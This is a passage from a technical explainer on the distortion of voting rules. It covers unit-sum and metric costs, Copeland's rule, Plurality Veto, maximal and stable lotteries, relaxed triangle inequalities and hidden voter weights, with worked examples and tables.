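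Requiring truthfulness therefore increases distortion by only a logarithmic factor under unit-sum but by a power of m under unit-range. For three alternatives and many voters, however, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen found that the best truthful rule using rankings guarantees between 0.616 and 0.641 of the best possible welfare, a distortion of about 1.6. They set each voter's utility to 1 for the favourite and 0 for the least favourite. Under unit-sum utilities, no rule, truthful or not, can guarantee a distortion below 1.835 for three alternatives. The normalisation that allows the better guarantee thus depends on the number of alternatives as well as on the rule.

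### Computing the best lottery for an election

Most elections are easier than the worst case. For any set of ballots, the instance-optimal lottery is the one with the lowest distortion. Boutilier and colleagues computed it with a linear program, which minimises or maximises a linear expression under linear constraints. Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues later devised a much smaller program, using their result that the worst unit-sum utilities are dichotomous, meaning that each voter has utility 1/r for each of their top r alternatives and 0 for the rest.

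For a given lottery, let Pᵢ(r) be its total probability of electing one of voter i's top r alternatives. A voter with dichotomous utilities then has expected utility Pᵢ(r)/r. The lottery's distortion is at most d exactly when every alternative a satisfies

$$\sum_i\ \max_{r}\ \frac1r\Big(\mathbf 1[\mathrm{rank}_i(a)\le r]-d\,P_i(r)\Big)\ \le\ 0.$$

The indicator **1** equals 1 if a is among the voter's top r alternatives and 0 otherwise. Each term of the sum is a voter's utility for a minus d times their expected utility from the lottery, with r chosen to make this difference as large as possible. Since r can be chosen separately for each voter, checking a given d takes time proportional to nm. Finding the exact distortion of a lottery takes time on the order of nm log(nm).

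Finding the best lottery is harder because both d and the probabilities are unknown, and the condition multiplies them together. Treating each product q(a) = d·p(a) as a single unknown avoids this problem. The probabilities add up to 1, so the q(a) add up to d, and minimising their sum gives the lowest distortion. Dividing each q(a) by that sum then gives the lottery. The resulting program has on the order of nm variables and constraints, compared with nm² for the earlier one. On 7,742 real preference profiles from the PrefLib library, the new program took a median of 0.84 seconds, compared with 51.6 seconds for the earlier one.

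On every profile, the instance-optimal lottery has distortion no higher than that of the Stable Lottery Rule, so its worst-case distortion is also of order √m.

The earlier election with the rankings a ≻ b ≻ c, b ≻ a ≻ c and a ≻ c ≻ b is small enough to solve by hand. Every voter prefers a to c, so the best lottery can leave out c and elect a with some probability p and b with probability 1 − p. Two sets of dichotomous utilities determine the best p.

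| Best alternative | The two voters who rank a first | The voter who ranks b first | Best welfare | Lottery's welfare | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1/3 for everything | 1 for b | 5/3 | 5/3 − p | 5/(5 − 3p) |
| a | 1 for a | 1/3 for everything | 7/3 | 1/3 + 2p | 7/(1 + 6p) |

Raising p increases the loss in the first row and reduces it in the second. The two losses are equal at p = 10/17 (about 0.59), where each is a factor of 17/11 (about 1.545).

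Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues proved that the worst cases under unit-range utilities involve only utilities of 0 and 1. If only the favourite's utility is fixed, the indifferent voters in the table have utility 1 for everything instead of 1/3. The two losses become 3/(3 − p) and 3/(1 + 2p), which both equal 9/7 at p = 2/3. The normalisation therefore affects which lottery is best for a given set of ballots, as well as the size of the guarantee.

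Dichotomous utilities also let researchers calculate exact worst-case distortions when there are few alternatives. Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues did this for positional scoring rules, which award points to alternatives according to their position on each ballot. The deterministic versions elect the alternative with the most points, while the randomised versions elect each alternative with probability proportional to its points. The table gives some of their results for unit-sum utilities.

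| Rule | 2 alternatives | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best deterministic scoring rule found | 3 | 5.5 | 8.333 | 11.418 |
| Favourite of a random voter | 1.522 | 2.155 | 3.000 | 4.000 |
| Harmonic rule (1/k + H_m/m points for kth place) | 1.714 | 2.276 | 2.751 | 3.173 |
| Harmonic scores alone | 1.556 | 1.987 | 2.354 | 2.682 |
| Best randomised scoring rule | 1.500 | 1.870 | 2.188 | 2.474 |
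| Lower bound for any rule | 1.500 | 1.835 | 2.092 | 2.303 |

With five alternatives, the best randomised scoring rule has distortion within 8% of the lower bound for all rules and less than a quarter of that of the best deterministic scoring rule. The order of growth of distortion as the number of alternatives becomes large can be a poor guide to small elections. The harmonic rule, which picks an alternative uniformly at random half the time, has the slowest order of growth of any randomised scoring rule, yet using the harmonic scores alone gives lower distortion for two to five alternatives.

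## Why does a metric bring the distortion of voting down to a constant?

Under unit-sum utilities, even the best lottery's distortion grows with the number of alternatives. Under metric costs, the best deterministic rules have distortion 3 and the best known lottery has distortion below 2.125, however many voters and alternatives there are. The difference arises because a metric links each voter's costs to everyone else's.

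### The quadrilateral inequality

A metric also contains distances between voters and between alternatives, but the social cost depends only on the distances from voters to alternatives. Goel, Krishnaswamy and Munagala (2017), in *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules*, proved that non-negative costs fit some metric whenever all voters v and v′ and all alternatives c and c′ satisfy the quadrilateral inequality,

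$$d(v,c)\ \le\ d(v,c')+d(v',c')+d(v',c).$$

Every metric satisfies this inequality, because the right-hand side is the length of a detour from v to c through c′ and v′. Conversely, Goel and colleagues show that any costs satisfying the inequality can be extended to a metric. They set the distance between two alternatives to the largest difference between any voter's costs for them, and the distance between two voters to the largest difference between their costs for any alternative. With these distances, the triangle inequality always holds.

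Any costs between 1 and 3 satisfy the condition, since the left-hand side is at most 3 and the right-hand side is at least 3. Every set of rankings therefore fits some metric, such as one that gives each voter's favourite a cost of 1, the least favourite a cost of 3, and the rest costs in between. So the metric assumption restricts only how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another.

Moving one term across shows what the restriction is:

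$$d(v,c)-d(v,c')\ \le\ d(v',c)+d(v',c').$$

The left-hand side is what voter v has at stake in the choice between c and c′. It cannot exceed the sum of any other voter's costs for the two alternatives. If one voter has a million at stake, every other voter's two costs must add up to at least a million, even for voters who barely care which alternative wins.

The housing example shows the effect. In it, 10% of residents are renters with 100 at stake, and the rest are homeowners with 1 at stake. Suppose acceptance costs a renter 0 and rejection costs a renter 100. A homeowner's two costs must add up to at least 100, so they are at least 50.5 for acceptance and 49.5 for rejection. At those minimums, acceptance costs 4,545 per hundred residents and rejection costs 5,455. The majority votes to reject the proposal, which costs 1.2 times as much as accepting it. When the same stakes were utilities,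 the ratio was about 11.

The absolute loss is 910 in both versions, so the metric does not help the renters. It brings the ratio close to 1 by adding a large cost to both outcomes for everyone else.

### Why a majority winner costs at most three times the optimum

Let b be the alternative with the lowest social cost (SC), and suppose at least half of the n voters prefer a to b. Let D be the distance between a and b.

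A voter i who prefers a has d(i, a) ≤ d(i, b). By the triangle inequality, D is at most d(i, a) + d(i, b), so this voter's cost for b is at least D/2. There are at least n/2 such voters, which gives SC(b) ≥ nD/4. Electing a instead of b costs these voters nothing extra, and each of the others pays at most D more. Therefore

$$\mathrm{SC}(a)\ \le\ \mathrm{SC}(b)+\frac{nD}{2}\ \le\ \mathrm{SC}(b)+2\,\mathrm{SC}(b)=3\,\mathrm{SC}(b).$$

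With arbitrary costs, the lower bound on SC(b) fails, because voters who prefer a might have costs close to zero for both alternatives, however much the other voters have at stake. No voter would lose more than D if we defined D as the largest amount that any voter has at stake between a and b.

If a share q of the voters prefer a to b, the same calculation gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{SC}(a)}{\mathrm{SC}(b)}\ \le\ \frac2q-1.$$

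The bound is 2 for a two-thirds majority. For the 90% majority in the housing example it is 11/9, or about 1.22, and it holds however high the renters' stakes are.

Even with a metric, some sensible rules don't have constant distortion. The Plurality winner may be ranked first by only 1/m of the voters, and the formula then gives 2m − 1, or 19 for ten alternatives. An election reaches this value if every alternative has the same number of first places and the winner's supporters are halfway between the winner and a single point where all the other alternatives and voters are located. For a constant bound, a rule must elect an alternative whose share of support against every rival does not shrink as m grows, or link the winner to the optimum in some other way.

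### Copeland's rule and distortion 5

An alternative that beats every other one head to head has distortion at most 3. Such an alternative may not exist, because majorities can form a cycle in which a beats c, c beats b and b beats a.

Copeland's rule handles cycles because, for every other alternative b, its winner a either beats b or beats some c that beats b. If neither were true, b would beat a as well as everything that a beats, and would have more victories than a.

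Applying the factor of 3 at each step would give 9. Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl proved in 2015 that the correct bound is 5, and counting both majorities together shows why. Let x be the distance from a to b, y the distance from b to c, and M the larger of the two. Let group A be half of the voters, all of whom prefer a to c, and let group C be half of the voters, all of whom prefer c to b. The groups may overlap.

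Each voter i in A is at most d(i, c) from a, and d(i, c) is at most y more than i's distance from b. Every other voter is at most x farther from a than from b. The voters' total distance from a therefore exceeds their total distance from b by at most n(x + y)/2, which is at most nM.

The cost of b is at least nM/4. Each voter in C has a cost of at least y/2 for b, which is enough if y is the larger distance. If x is larger, each voter in A also has a cost of at least (x − y)/2 for b, because x ≤ d(i, a) + d(i, b) ≤ 2d(i, b) + y. A voter in both groups prefers a to b and so has a cost of at least x/2, which equals y/2 + (x − y)/2. The bounds for the two groups can therefore be added, which gives a total of at least nx/4. The extra cost of a is thus at most four times the cost of b.

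The following costs show that Copeland's rule can lose a factor of almost 5.

| Ranking | Cost of a | Cost of b | Cost of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| b ≻ a ≻ c | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| c ≻ b ≻ a | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Total for one voter of each kind | 5 | 1 | 3 |

With a thousand voters of each kind and one more voter, who ranks a ≻ c ≻ b and has a cost of 2 for every alternative, a beats c and c beats b by 1,001 votes to 1,000, while b beats a by 2,000 to 1. Each alternative wins once, so a tie-break can elect a, although all but one of the voters prefer b to a. As Goel and colleagues observe, a deterministic rule that uses only the direction of each majority cannot distinguish the three alternatives in a cycle, so no such rule has distortion below 5.

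Ranked Pairs takes the size of each majority into account by accepting head-to-head results from the largest majority to the smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle. Researchers initially conjectured that its distortion was 3, but Goel and colleagues constructed elections in which it approaches 5, and Kempe later proved that it grows at least as fast as √m. In 2019 Munagala and Wang reduced the best known upper bound for any rule to 2 + √5, or about 4.236, with a weighted variant of Copeland's approach.

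### Plurality Veto and distortion 3

Munagala and Wang also found a condition that guarantees distortion 3. It requires a way to assign each voter v a partner u, with every voter serving as a partner exactly once, such that v likes the winner w at least as much as u's favourite, top(u). Voters may be their own partners. If o is the optimal alternative, then

$$d(v,w)\ \le\ d(v,\mathrm{top}(u))\ \le\ d(v,o)+d(u,o)+d(u,\mathrm{top}(u))\ \le\ d(v,o)+2\,d(u,o).$$

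The middle step uses the quadrilateral inequality, and the last step holds because u likes top(u) at least as much as o. Summing over all voters gives SC(w) ≤ 3 SC(o).

Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah proved in 2020 that every election has an alternative that meets this condition, which had been an open question. Their rule, Plurality Matching, checks the alternatives until it finds one with a suitable assignment of partners. The best distortion a deterministic rule can guarantee is therefore 3, since the evenly split election rules out anything lower.

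In *PLURALITYVETO*, Kizilkaya and Kempe found a much simpler rule that always elects such an alternative. Under Plurality Veto, each alternative starts with one point for every voter who ranks it first. Then, one at a time and in any order, each voter removes one point from the alternative they like least among those that still have points. The alternative that loses the last point wins.

In the following election with five voters, a and c start with two points each and b starts with one.

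| Voter | Ranking | Removes a point from | Points left for a, b, c | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a ≻ b ≻ c | c | 2, 1, 1 | 4 |
| 2 | a ≻ b ≻ c | c | 2, 1, 0 | 5 |
| 3 | b ≻ c ≻ a | a | 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 4 | c ≻ b ≻ a | a | 0, 1, 0 | 2 |
| 5 | c ≻ b ≻ a | b | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

The winner is b, which also beats both rivals head to head. Plurality would have had to break a tie between a and c.

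The last column shows why the distortion is at most 3. Each point comes from one voter's first-place vote, so the voter who removes it can take the voter who gave it as a partner. For example, voter 1 removes a point that voter 4 gave to c. Voter 1 chose c as the worst of the alternatives that still had points, and b was one of them, so voter 1 likes b at least as much as c. The same reasoning applies to every turn, which gives the assignment that the proof needs.

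The points have to come from first places because nobody knows which alternative is optimal, and only a voter's favourite is sure to be at least as close to that voter as the optimum. Peters (2023), in *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion*, observed that every method then known to achieve distortion 3 relied on this step. Peters also proved that the condition on partners is equivalent to Hervé Moulin's older idea of the proportional veto core, in which a group with a given share of the voters can block a corresponding share of the alternatives. Applying it here means counting each alternative once for every first place it has.

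The order of voting can change the winner. If voters 3, 4 and 5 go first in the example, they remove both of a's points and b's only point, so c wins, and the guarantee of 3 still holds. Kizilkaya and Kempe later removed the dependence on order with Simultaneous Plurality Veto, in which all voters reduce the scores continuously and at the same speed. It elects b in this example.

### Why lotteries needed two sources of information

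Random Dictatorship elects the favourite of a randomly drawn voter. Its distortion is at most 3 − 2/n. The proof uses the same chain of inequalities as Plurality Veto, but each voter's partner is equally likely to be any voter, including themselves. The 2/n reduction comes from the cases in which a voter is their own partner, because the drawn voter is at least as close to their own favourite as to the optimal candidate.

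The evenly split election shows only that lotteries cannot have distortion below 2. Goel and colleagues conjectured that some lottery achieves 2, but Pulyassary and Swamy disproved this in 2021 with a lower bound of 2.0631. Charikar and Ramakrishnan independently proved a stronger lower bound of 2.11264, which remains the best known.

The upper bound of 3 was not improved until 2023, because two large families of rules cannot guarantee a constant below 3. Rules in the first family elect only voters' favourites. Suppose each of n voters has a different favourite, all share the same second choice z, and each is at distance 1 from their top two candidates and 3 from the rest. The total distance from the voters is n for z and 3n − 2 for each favourite, so a rule that elects only favourites has distortion at least 3 − 2/n, which approaches 3 as n grows.

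The other family consists of rules that use only head-to-head totals. Goel and colleagues constructed rankings in which every pair of alternatives splits the voters evenly. Half of the voters stand at one alternative and have a cost of 0 for it and 2 for every other, while the other half have a cost of 1 for every alternative. With n voters, the total cost is n/2 for that alternative and 3n/2 for each of the others, but the totals are the same whichever alternative it is. As the number of alternatives grows, the distortion of any lottery based on these totals approaches 3.

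Charikar, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier*, got the distortion below 3 by combining the two kinds of information. They started from maximal lotteries, an idea from the 1960s. A maximal lottery is an optimal random strategy for a game in which two players each name an alternative and a randomly drawn voter decides which is better. No alternative beats it more than half of the time, averaged over voters and draws. If one alternative beats all others head to head, the lottery always elects it.

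Charikar and colleagues proved that maximal lotteries have distortion 3, the best possible for rules based on head-to-head totals. They also found that the distortion gets close to 3 only if nearly half of the voters are tightly clustered around the optimal alternative. In those elections, picking a random voter and electing their favourite among the alternatives that pass a test similar to Copeland's works well. Mixing this rule with maximal lotteries gave a distortion of at most 2.753.

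In August 2026, Frank, in *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem*, and Ye, in *Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion*, independently found a simpler mixture with distortion 2.5. It uses a maximal lottery with probability 1/2. Otherwise it runs the simultaneous veto and elects each alternative with probability proportional to its average score over the process. In the election with five voters, the veto half elects a, b and c with probabilities of about 0.27, 0.35 and 0.39, and the maximal lottery always elects b, so the mixture elects b with probability 0.67.

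The proof treats each distance t separately. Let r be the share of voters who prefer some alternative to another that is more than t closer to the optimum. These voters cannot be very close to the optimum themselves, so if r is large, even the optimum has a large total distance to the voters. Let ℓ be the probability that an alternative drawn from the lottery is more than t from the optimum and that a randomly drawn voter ranks it below every alternative within t of the optimum. Charikar and colleagues had shown that a lottery has distortion at most 1 + 2γ if, in the worst-case metrics, ℓ ≤ γr for every t.

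For a maximal lottery, ℓ is at most r and also at most 1/2. For the veto lottery, it is at most r², because voters who agree about which alternatives are bad remove them quickly. The equal mixture therefore satisfies

$$\ell\ \le\ \frac{r^2+\min(r,\tfrac12)}{2}\ \le\ \frac34\,r,$$

which gives a distortion of at most 1 + 2 · 3/4 = 5/2. When r is 0.1, the veto bound is only 0.01. When r is 1, the veto bound is also 1 and the maximal lottery's bound of 1/2 is the useful one.

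Ye also proved that no mixture of this form has distortion below 5/2, even if the probability of using each half depends on the ballots and the veto scores at different times have different weights.

### Stable lotteries

The next improvements came from a single lottery, the stable k-lottery, which builds on the idea behind the Stable Lottery Rule's committees. If one draws k alternatives from it independently, a random voter prefers any given challenger to all of them with probability at most 1/(k + 1). The rule elects one alternative drawn from this lottery. The stable k-lottery is a maximal lottery when k = 1 and approaches Random Dictatorship as k grows.

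Suppose 60% of voters prefer a to b and 40% prefer b to a. For each of three lotteries, the table shows the worst loss over all metrics in which b is the better alternative, and the worst loss over all metrics in which a is better.

| Lottery | Probability of electing a | Loss if b is better | Loss if a is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Dictatorship | 0.6 | 1.80 | 2.20 |
| Stable 2-lottery | 0.8 | 2.07 | 1.60 |
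| Maximal lottery | 1 | 2.33 | 1.00 |

Random Dictatorship gives the minority's choice too much probability for this election, and the maximal lottery gives it none. The stable 2-lottery has a lower worst-case loss than either. If at least two-thirds of voters prefer *a*, it also elects *a* with certainty, as the maximal lottery does.

These lotteries have a property called stationarity, which means that electing a random voter's favourite among k + 1 draws from a stable k-lottery gives each alternative the same probability of winning as it had in the lottery. In the example, there are three draws from the lottery (0.8, 0.2). A voter who prefers a picks a unless all three draws are b, so with probability 0.992. A voter who prefers b picks a only if all three draws are a, so with probability 0.512. Averaged over the voters, a wins with probability 0.6 × 0.992 + 0.4 × 0.512 = 0.8, the same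 as in the lottery.

*Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) uses stationarity to prove its bounds one voter at a time. If each voter's extra cost from the lottery were at most some fixed multiple of that voter's cost for the optimum, summing over the voters would bound the distortion. But a voter located exactly at the optimum has a cost of 0 for it and a positive extra cost from the lottery, so no multiple is large enough.

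The solution is to add a correction to each voter's extra cost, using a function Φ that increases with an alternative's distance from the optimum. The correction is the expected Φ of the voter's favourite among k + 1 draws, minus the expected Φ of a single draw. It is negative for a voter at the optimum, because their favourite among several draws tends to be closer to the optimum than a single draw. It can be positive for other voters, but those voters also have some cost for the optimum, which can offset it. By stationarity, the corrections average zero over all voters, so summing the corrected inequalities bounds the true cost.

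For example, in the worst case in which b is better, the alternatives are 1 apart, a's supporters stand halfway between them, and b's supporters stand at b. The function Φ is then 0 for b and 25/9 for a.

| | Supporters of a (60%) | Supporters of b (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of b | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Extra cost of the lottery | 0 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| Correction | +0.533 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Corrected extra cost | 0.533 | 0 | 0.32 |

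Before the correction, the extra cost of b's supporters can exceed any multiple of their cost for b. After it, each voter's corrected extra cost is at most 1.067 times their cost for b, so the lottery's cost is at most 2.067 times that of b.

The argument gives a distortion bound of 7/3 for both k = 2 and k = 3. More draws raise the bound again, to about 2.58 for ten draws and towards 3 as the lottery approaches Random Dictatorship.

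### The best bounds for lotteries

Shah used random-size stable lotteries, in which the number of draws, k, is itself random. He proved that choosing k from 1, 2, 9 and 10 in suitable proportions gives a distortion of at most 2.1441, and that no fixed choice of proportions can achieve less than 2.136. Cai and colleagues report that Shah later lowered the upper bound to roughly 2.136.

Cai and colleagues generalised stable lotteries to g-stable lotteries. For a given voter and lottery, they define an alternative's rank as the probability that the voter prefers it to a random draw, with a fair tie-break if the draw is the same alternative. A challenger with rank r beats k independent draws with probability r^k. The generalisation replaces r^k with any continuous, non-decreasing function g(r). A g-stable lottery minimises the highest average of g(r) across voters that any challenger achieves,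 and this minimised value is never more than the integral of g from 0 to 1.

Stationarity takes a more general form here. We draw a random voter and line up the alternatives from that voter's least to most preferred, giving each a width equal to its probability in the lottery. We then pick a point on this line, with density proportional to g(r) at position r. The alternative at that point again follows the original lottery, so the corrections still cancel.

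The choice of g determines which voters the rule gives most weight to. Voters who rank the optimum above every alternative the lottery might elect are the most dangerous, because they may be located exactly at the optimum, where they add nothing to its cost and a great deal to the lottery's. A function that rises steeply near r = 1 limits how many such voters there can be, but one that rises too steeply makes the rule resemble Random Dictatorship. Cai and colleagues constructed elections that penalise a g that is too steep or not steep enough, and used them to work out a nearly optimal g.

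The resulting lottery has distortion at most 2.1248, and a computer-checked proof lowers this bound to 2.12466. The same work shows that no g-stable lottery can have distortion below 2.12465. Since the lower bound for all lotteries is 2.11264, closing the gap of about 0.012 would take a different type of rule, a stronger lower bound, or both. Cai and colleagues credit the language models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra with the main ideas of their analysis, and Shah obtained his proofs with GPT-5.6 Sol.

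In November 2026, *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) addressed how much randomness a rule needs by proving that every election has a lottery over just two alternatives whose distortion is below 3 by a fixed amount. That amount is far too small to matter in practice, but the improvement is substantial when one alternative is popular. If half of the voters share a favourite, some lottery over two alternatives has distortion at most 7/3, and no rule that always restricts itself to two alternatives can guarantee less than 7/3. The paper still lists 2.1248 as the best upper bound for lotteries in general.

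## How much of the metric assumption do the constant bounds need?

The proof that Plurality Veto has distortion 3 uses the triangle inequality to bound a voter's distance to the winner by the length of a detour. Real costs need not satisfy this inequality. A cost may rise faster than distance, as when walking two kilometres is more than twice as tiring as walking one. It may also depend on other factors. Gkatzelis and colleagues mention facilities that are on someone's way to work, and voters whose friends or parents influence their choice.

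### Relaxing the triangle inequality

Anagnostides, Fotakis and Patsilinakos (2021), in *Dimensionality, Coordination, and Robustness in Voting*, studied costs that satisfy the triangle inequality only up to a factor ρ of at least 1:

$$d(x,z)\ \le\ \rho\,\big(d(x,y)+d(y,z)\big).$$

This is the ordinary inequality when ρ = 1, while ρ = 10 allows the direct distance to be up to ten times the length of a detour.

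The argument about partners still works, but each use of the inequality now adds a factor of ρ. As before, each voter v has a partner u such that v likes the winner w at least as much as u's favourite, top(u). If o is the optimal alternative, then

$$d(v,w)\ \le\ d(v,\mathrm{top}(u))\ \le\ \rho\,d(v,o)+\rho^2\big(d(u,o)+d(u,\mathrm{top}(u))\big)\ \le\ \rho\,d(v,o)+2\rho^2\,d(u,o).$$

Summing over all voters shows that Plurality Matching has distortion at most 2ρ² + ρ. The same bound holds for Plurality Veto because its winner meets the same condition.

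The evenly split election gives a lower bound. Suppose the rule elects b, whose supporters have a cost of 1 for both alternatives, while a's supporters have a cost close to 0 for a. A detour through a then allows a distance of about ρ between the two groups of supporters, and a detour through b's supporters allows a distance of about ρ(ρ + 1) between a's supporters and b. With one supporter of each alternative, the total cost is about ρ² + ρ + 1 for b and about 1 for a, so no deterministic rule has distortion below ρ² + ρ + 1.

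| ρ | Lower bound for any deterministic rule | Upper bound for Plurality Matching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 10 |
| 10 | 111 | 210 |

For any fixed ρ, the distortion is bounded by a constant that doesn't depend on the number of voters or alternatives. The constant grows like ρ² because a larger ρ allows more extreme costs. If the distance between any two voters, and between any two alternatives, is 2ρ, then any costs between 1 and 2ρ² + ρ satisfy the relaxed inequality. This range is 1 to 3 for an ordinary metric (ρ = 1) and 1 to 210 for ρ = 10. Any table of positive costs therefore satisfies the inequality once ρ is large enough, so without a limit on ρ the distortion is unbounded, as it is for arbitrary costs.

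In the housing example, each renter has 100 at stake, and an ordinary metric requires each homeowner's two costs to add up to at least 100. With ρ = 10 they need only add up to 1. Rejection can then cost each renter 100 and each homeowner nothing, while acceptance costs each homeowner 1 and each renter nothing. For every hundred residents, rejection, which the majority chooses, costs 1,000 in total and acceptance costs 90. The loss is a factor of about 11, as it was with utilities, whereas the ordinary metric reduced it to 1.2.

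Squared Euclidean distance satisfies the relaxed inequality with ρ = 2. Place a at 0 and b at 2 on a line, with b's supporters at 1 and a's supporters at a distance δ from a, on the side away from b. If b wins, the loss is

$$\frac{1+(2+\delta)^2}{1+\delta^2}.$$

This ratio is 5 when a's supporters are at a, and it rises to 3 + 2√2 (about 5.83) when δ is about 0.41. Moving them slightly beyond a barely changes their squared distance from a but adds considerably to their squared distance from b. With ordinary distances, the same move lowers the ratio. Anagnostides and colleagues' lower bound of 5.83 for squared distances is below the general bound of 7 because ρ = 2 also allows costs that are not squared distances.

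The upper bound of 10 also improves, because the unsquared distances still obey the triangle inequality. The original partner argument gives d(v, w) ≤ d(v, o) + 2d(u, o). Squaring both sides and using (x + 2y)² ≤ 3x² + 6y² shows that Plurality Matching has distortion at most 9.

### Stronger assumptions about the space

In an ultrametric, the distance between two points is at most the longer leg of any detour:

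$$d(x,z)\ \le\ \max\{d(x,y),\,d(y,z)\}.$$

If the distance between two points depends only on the longest stretch of the journey between them, the optimum o is at most d(u, o) from top(u), since u likes top(u) at least as much as o. The partner argument then gives d(v, w) ≤ d(v, o) + d(u, o), so Plurality Matching has distortion at most 2.

No deterministic rule can do better. In the evenly split election, a's supporters may be located at a, while b's supporters are at distance 1 from both alternatives. An ordinary metric would allow a's supporters to be at distance 2 from b, but an ultrametric allows only 1. If b is elected, every voter is at distance 1 from the winner. If a is elected, only b's supporters are, so the total distance is half as large. Even under the ultrametric assumption, Anagnostides and colleagues list lower bounds of m for Plurality and Borda.

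Assuming that the metric space has few dimensions helps less. The evenly split election fits on a line, so even on a line deterministic rules cannot guarantee a distortion below 3, and Plurality and Borda can still reach 2m − 1. The assumption does help the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places. Its distortion grows at least as fast as √(log m) in general metric spaces, but no faster than log log m in Euclidean spaces with a fixed number of dimensions.

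### Hidden weights

The metric model also assumes that voters at the same distance from an alternative have the same cost for it. Suppose instead that voter i's cost for an alternative a is λᵢ·d(i, a), where the weight λᵢ is positive and is not given to the rule. Changing the weight does not change the voter's ranking.

*Metric Distortion of Social Welfare Functions* (Kizilkaya, Aggarwal and Micha, 2026) gives an example with two voters. Alternatives a and b are 1 apart, with one voter at each. If the voter at b has weight x and the voter at a has weight 1, the total cost is x when a wins and 1 when b wins, so the distortion from electing a grows without limit as x grows. As with arbitrary costs, a lottery does not help.

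The loss is limited if the weights are. Suppose they all lie between 1 and x. Multiplying the partner inequality by λᵥ gives

$$\lambda_v\,d(v,w)\ \le\ \lambda_v\,d(v,o)+2\lambda_v\,d(u,o)\ \le\ \lambda_v\,d(v,o)+2x\,\lambda_u\,d(u,o),$$

because λᵥ is at most x times λᵤ. Plurality Matching therefore has distortion at most 2x + 1. The evenly split election shows that no deterministic rule can guarantee less, since the losing side's supporters may stand at their favourite with weight x while the others stand halfway with weight 1. If some voters care ten times as much as others about the same distance, the best guarantee rises from 3 to 21.

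Knowing how strongly each voter prefers one candidate to another does not solve this problem. *Awareness of Voter Passion Greatly Improves the Distortion of Metric Social Choice* (Abramowitz, Anshelevich and Zhu, 2019) gives rules the exact ratio of each voter's distances to any two candidates. Its deterministic rules have distortion √2 for two candidates and at most 2 for more.

The remaining loss arises because voters with the same cost ratio can be at different distances. Suppose half the voters have costs of 0.71 for a and 1.71 for b, and the other half have costs of 0.71 for a and 0.29 for b. Every voter's less preferred candidate costs about 2.41 times as much as their favourite, so a rule might elect b. For one voter from each half, b costs 2 in total and a costs about 1.41, so the loss is √2. The metric keeps the loss this small by limiting how far the two groups' costs can differ.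 A hidden weight removes that limit and cancels out of every ratio, so the loss in the two-voter example remains unbounded.

### When the outcome is a ranking

Hidden weights also cause losses when they are normalised. In their August 2026 paper, Kizilkaya and colleagues mainly study rules that rank all the candidates, as a hiring committee does when it needs a list of reserves. Each voter has a weight for every position in the final ranking, and higher positions weigh at least as much as lower ones. The voter's cost is the sum of their distances to the candidates, each multiplied by the weight of that candidate's position.

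If the rule knows the weights, filling each position in turn with a weighted version of Plurality Veto gives distortion 3. Plurality Veto also achieves 3 if the weights are unknown but the same for everyone. If the weights are unknown and may differ between voters, the best possible distortion is of order m, even when each voter's weights sum to 1.

Suppose five of ten candidates are at voter u's location and the other five are at voter v's, at distance 1. The rule must rank one of them first. Suppose it picks one at v's location. Voter u may care only about the first position, and so has cost 1. Voter v may spread the weight equally over the first five positions. A ranking with one of u's candidates first, followed by four of v's, would then have cost 0 for u and 1/5 for v, so the rule's ranking has at least five times the total cost.

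In general, the same construction gives a lower bound of m/2, because u's weight on the first position is m/2 times v's even though both voters have the same total weight. Fixing the first position's weight at 1 for everyone still gives a lower bound of m/4, because the voters' total weights can then differ by a factor of m. Repeated use of Plurality Veto has distortion at most 8m + 3 when total weights are equal and at most 4m + 1 when the first position's weight is fixed at 1.

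### Turning distances into utilities

We can turn distances into utilities by subtracting each one from a constant K that is at least as large as every distance. The best alternative stays the same, but the ratio between its value and the winner's depends on K.

The table compares two elections in which half the voters prefer a, half prefer b, and a wins. In the first, the average cost is 0.75 for a and 0.25 for b. In the second, a's supporters have a cost of 1 for both alternatives, while b's supporters have a cost of 1 for a and 0.8 for b. The average cost is therefore 1 for a and 0.9 for b.

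| Measure | First election | Second election |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of costs | 3 | 1.11 |
| Ratio of welfare, K = 1 | 3 | infinite |
| Ratio of welfare, K = 2 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Ratio of welfare, K = 10 | 1.05 | 1.01 |

As K increases, the welfare ratio approaches 1 in both elections, although nobody's gains or losses from the decision change. A cost guarantee of 3 therefore implies no particular welfare guarantee until something fixes the zero point. A metric cost of zero means that the voter and the alternative are in the same place. Unit-sum utilities set a different zero point, and a voter can value every alternative except their favourite at zero.

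Subtracting unit-sum utilities from 1 always gives metric costs, for any number of alternatives. The quadrilateral inequality of Goel and colleagues becomes

$$u_v(c')+u_{v'}(c)+u_{v'}(c')\ \le\ 2+u_v(c).$$

The first term is at most 1, and the next two add up to at most 1 because they belong to the same voter. Plurality Veto therefore keeps the total of 1 − u within a factor of 3 of the lowest possible in every unit-sum election, although the welfare of the candidate it elects can still be very low.

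Suppose 499 voters rank a ≻ c ≻ b, another 499 rank b ≻ c ≻ a, and the last two rank c first. Under Plurality Veto, the first group removes all of b's points, the second removes all of a's, and c wins. If every voter has utility 1 for their favourite and 0 for the rest, c has welfare 2 and a has 499, so the welfare ratio is about 250. If cost is 1 minus utility, c has cost 998 and a has 501, so the cost ratio is just under 2. With more voters in the two large groups, the welfare ratio grows without limit while the cost ratio stays below 2. Gkatzelis and colleagues used a similar construction to prove that Plurality Veto's unit-sum distortion is at least of order n/m.

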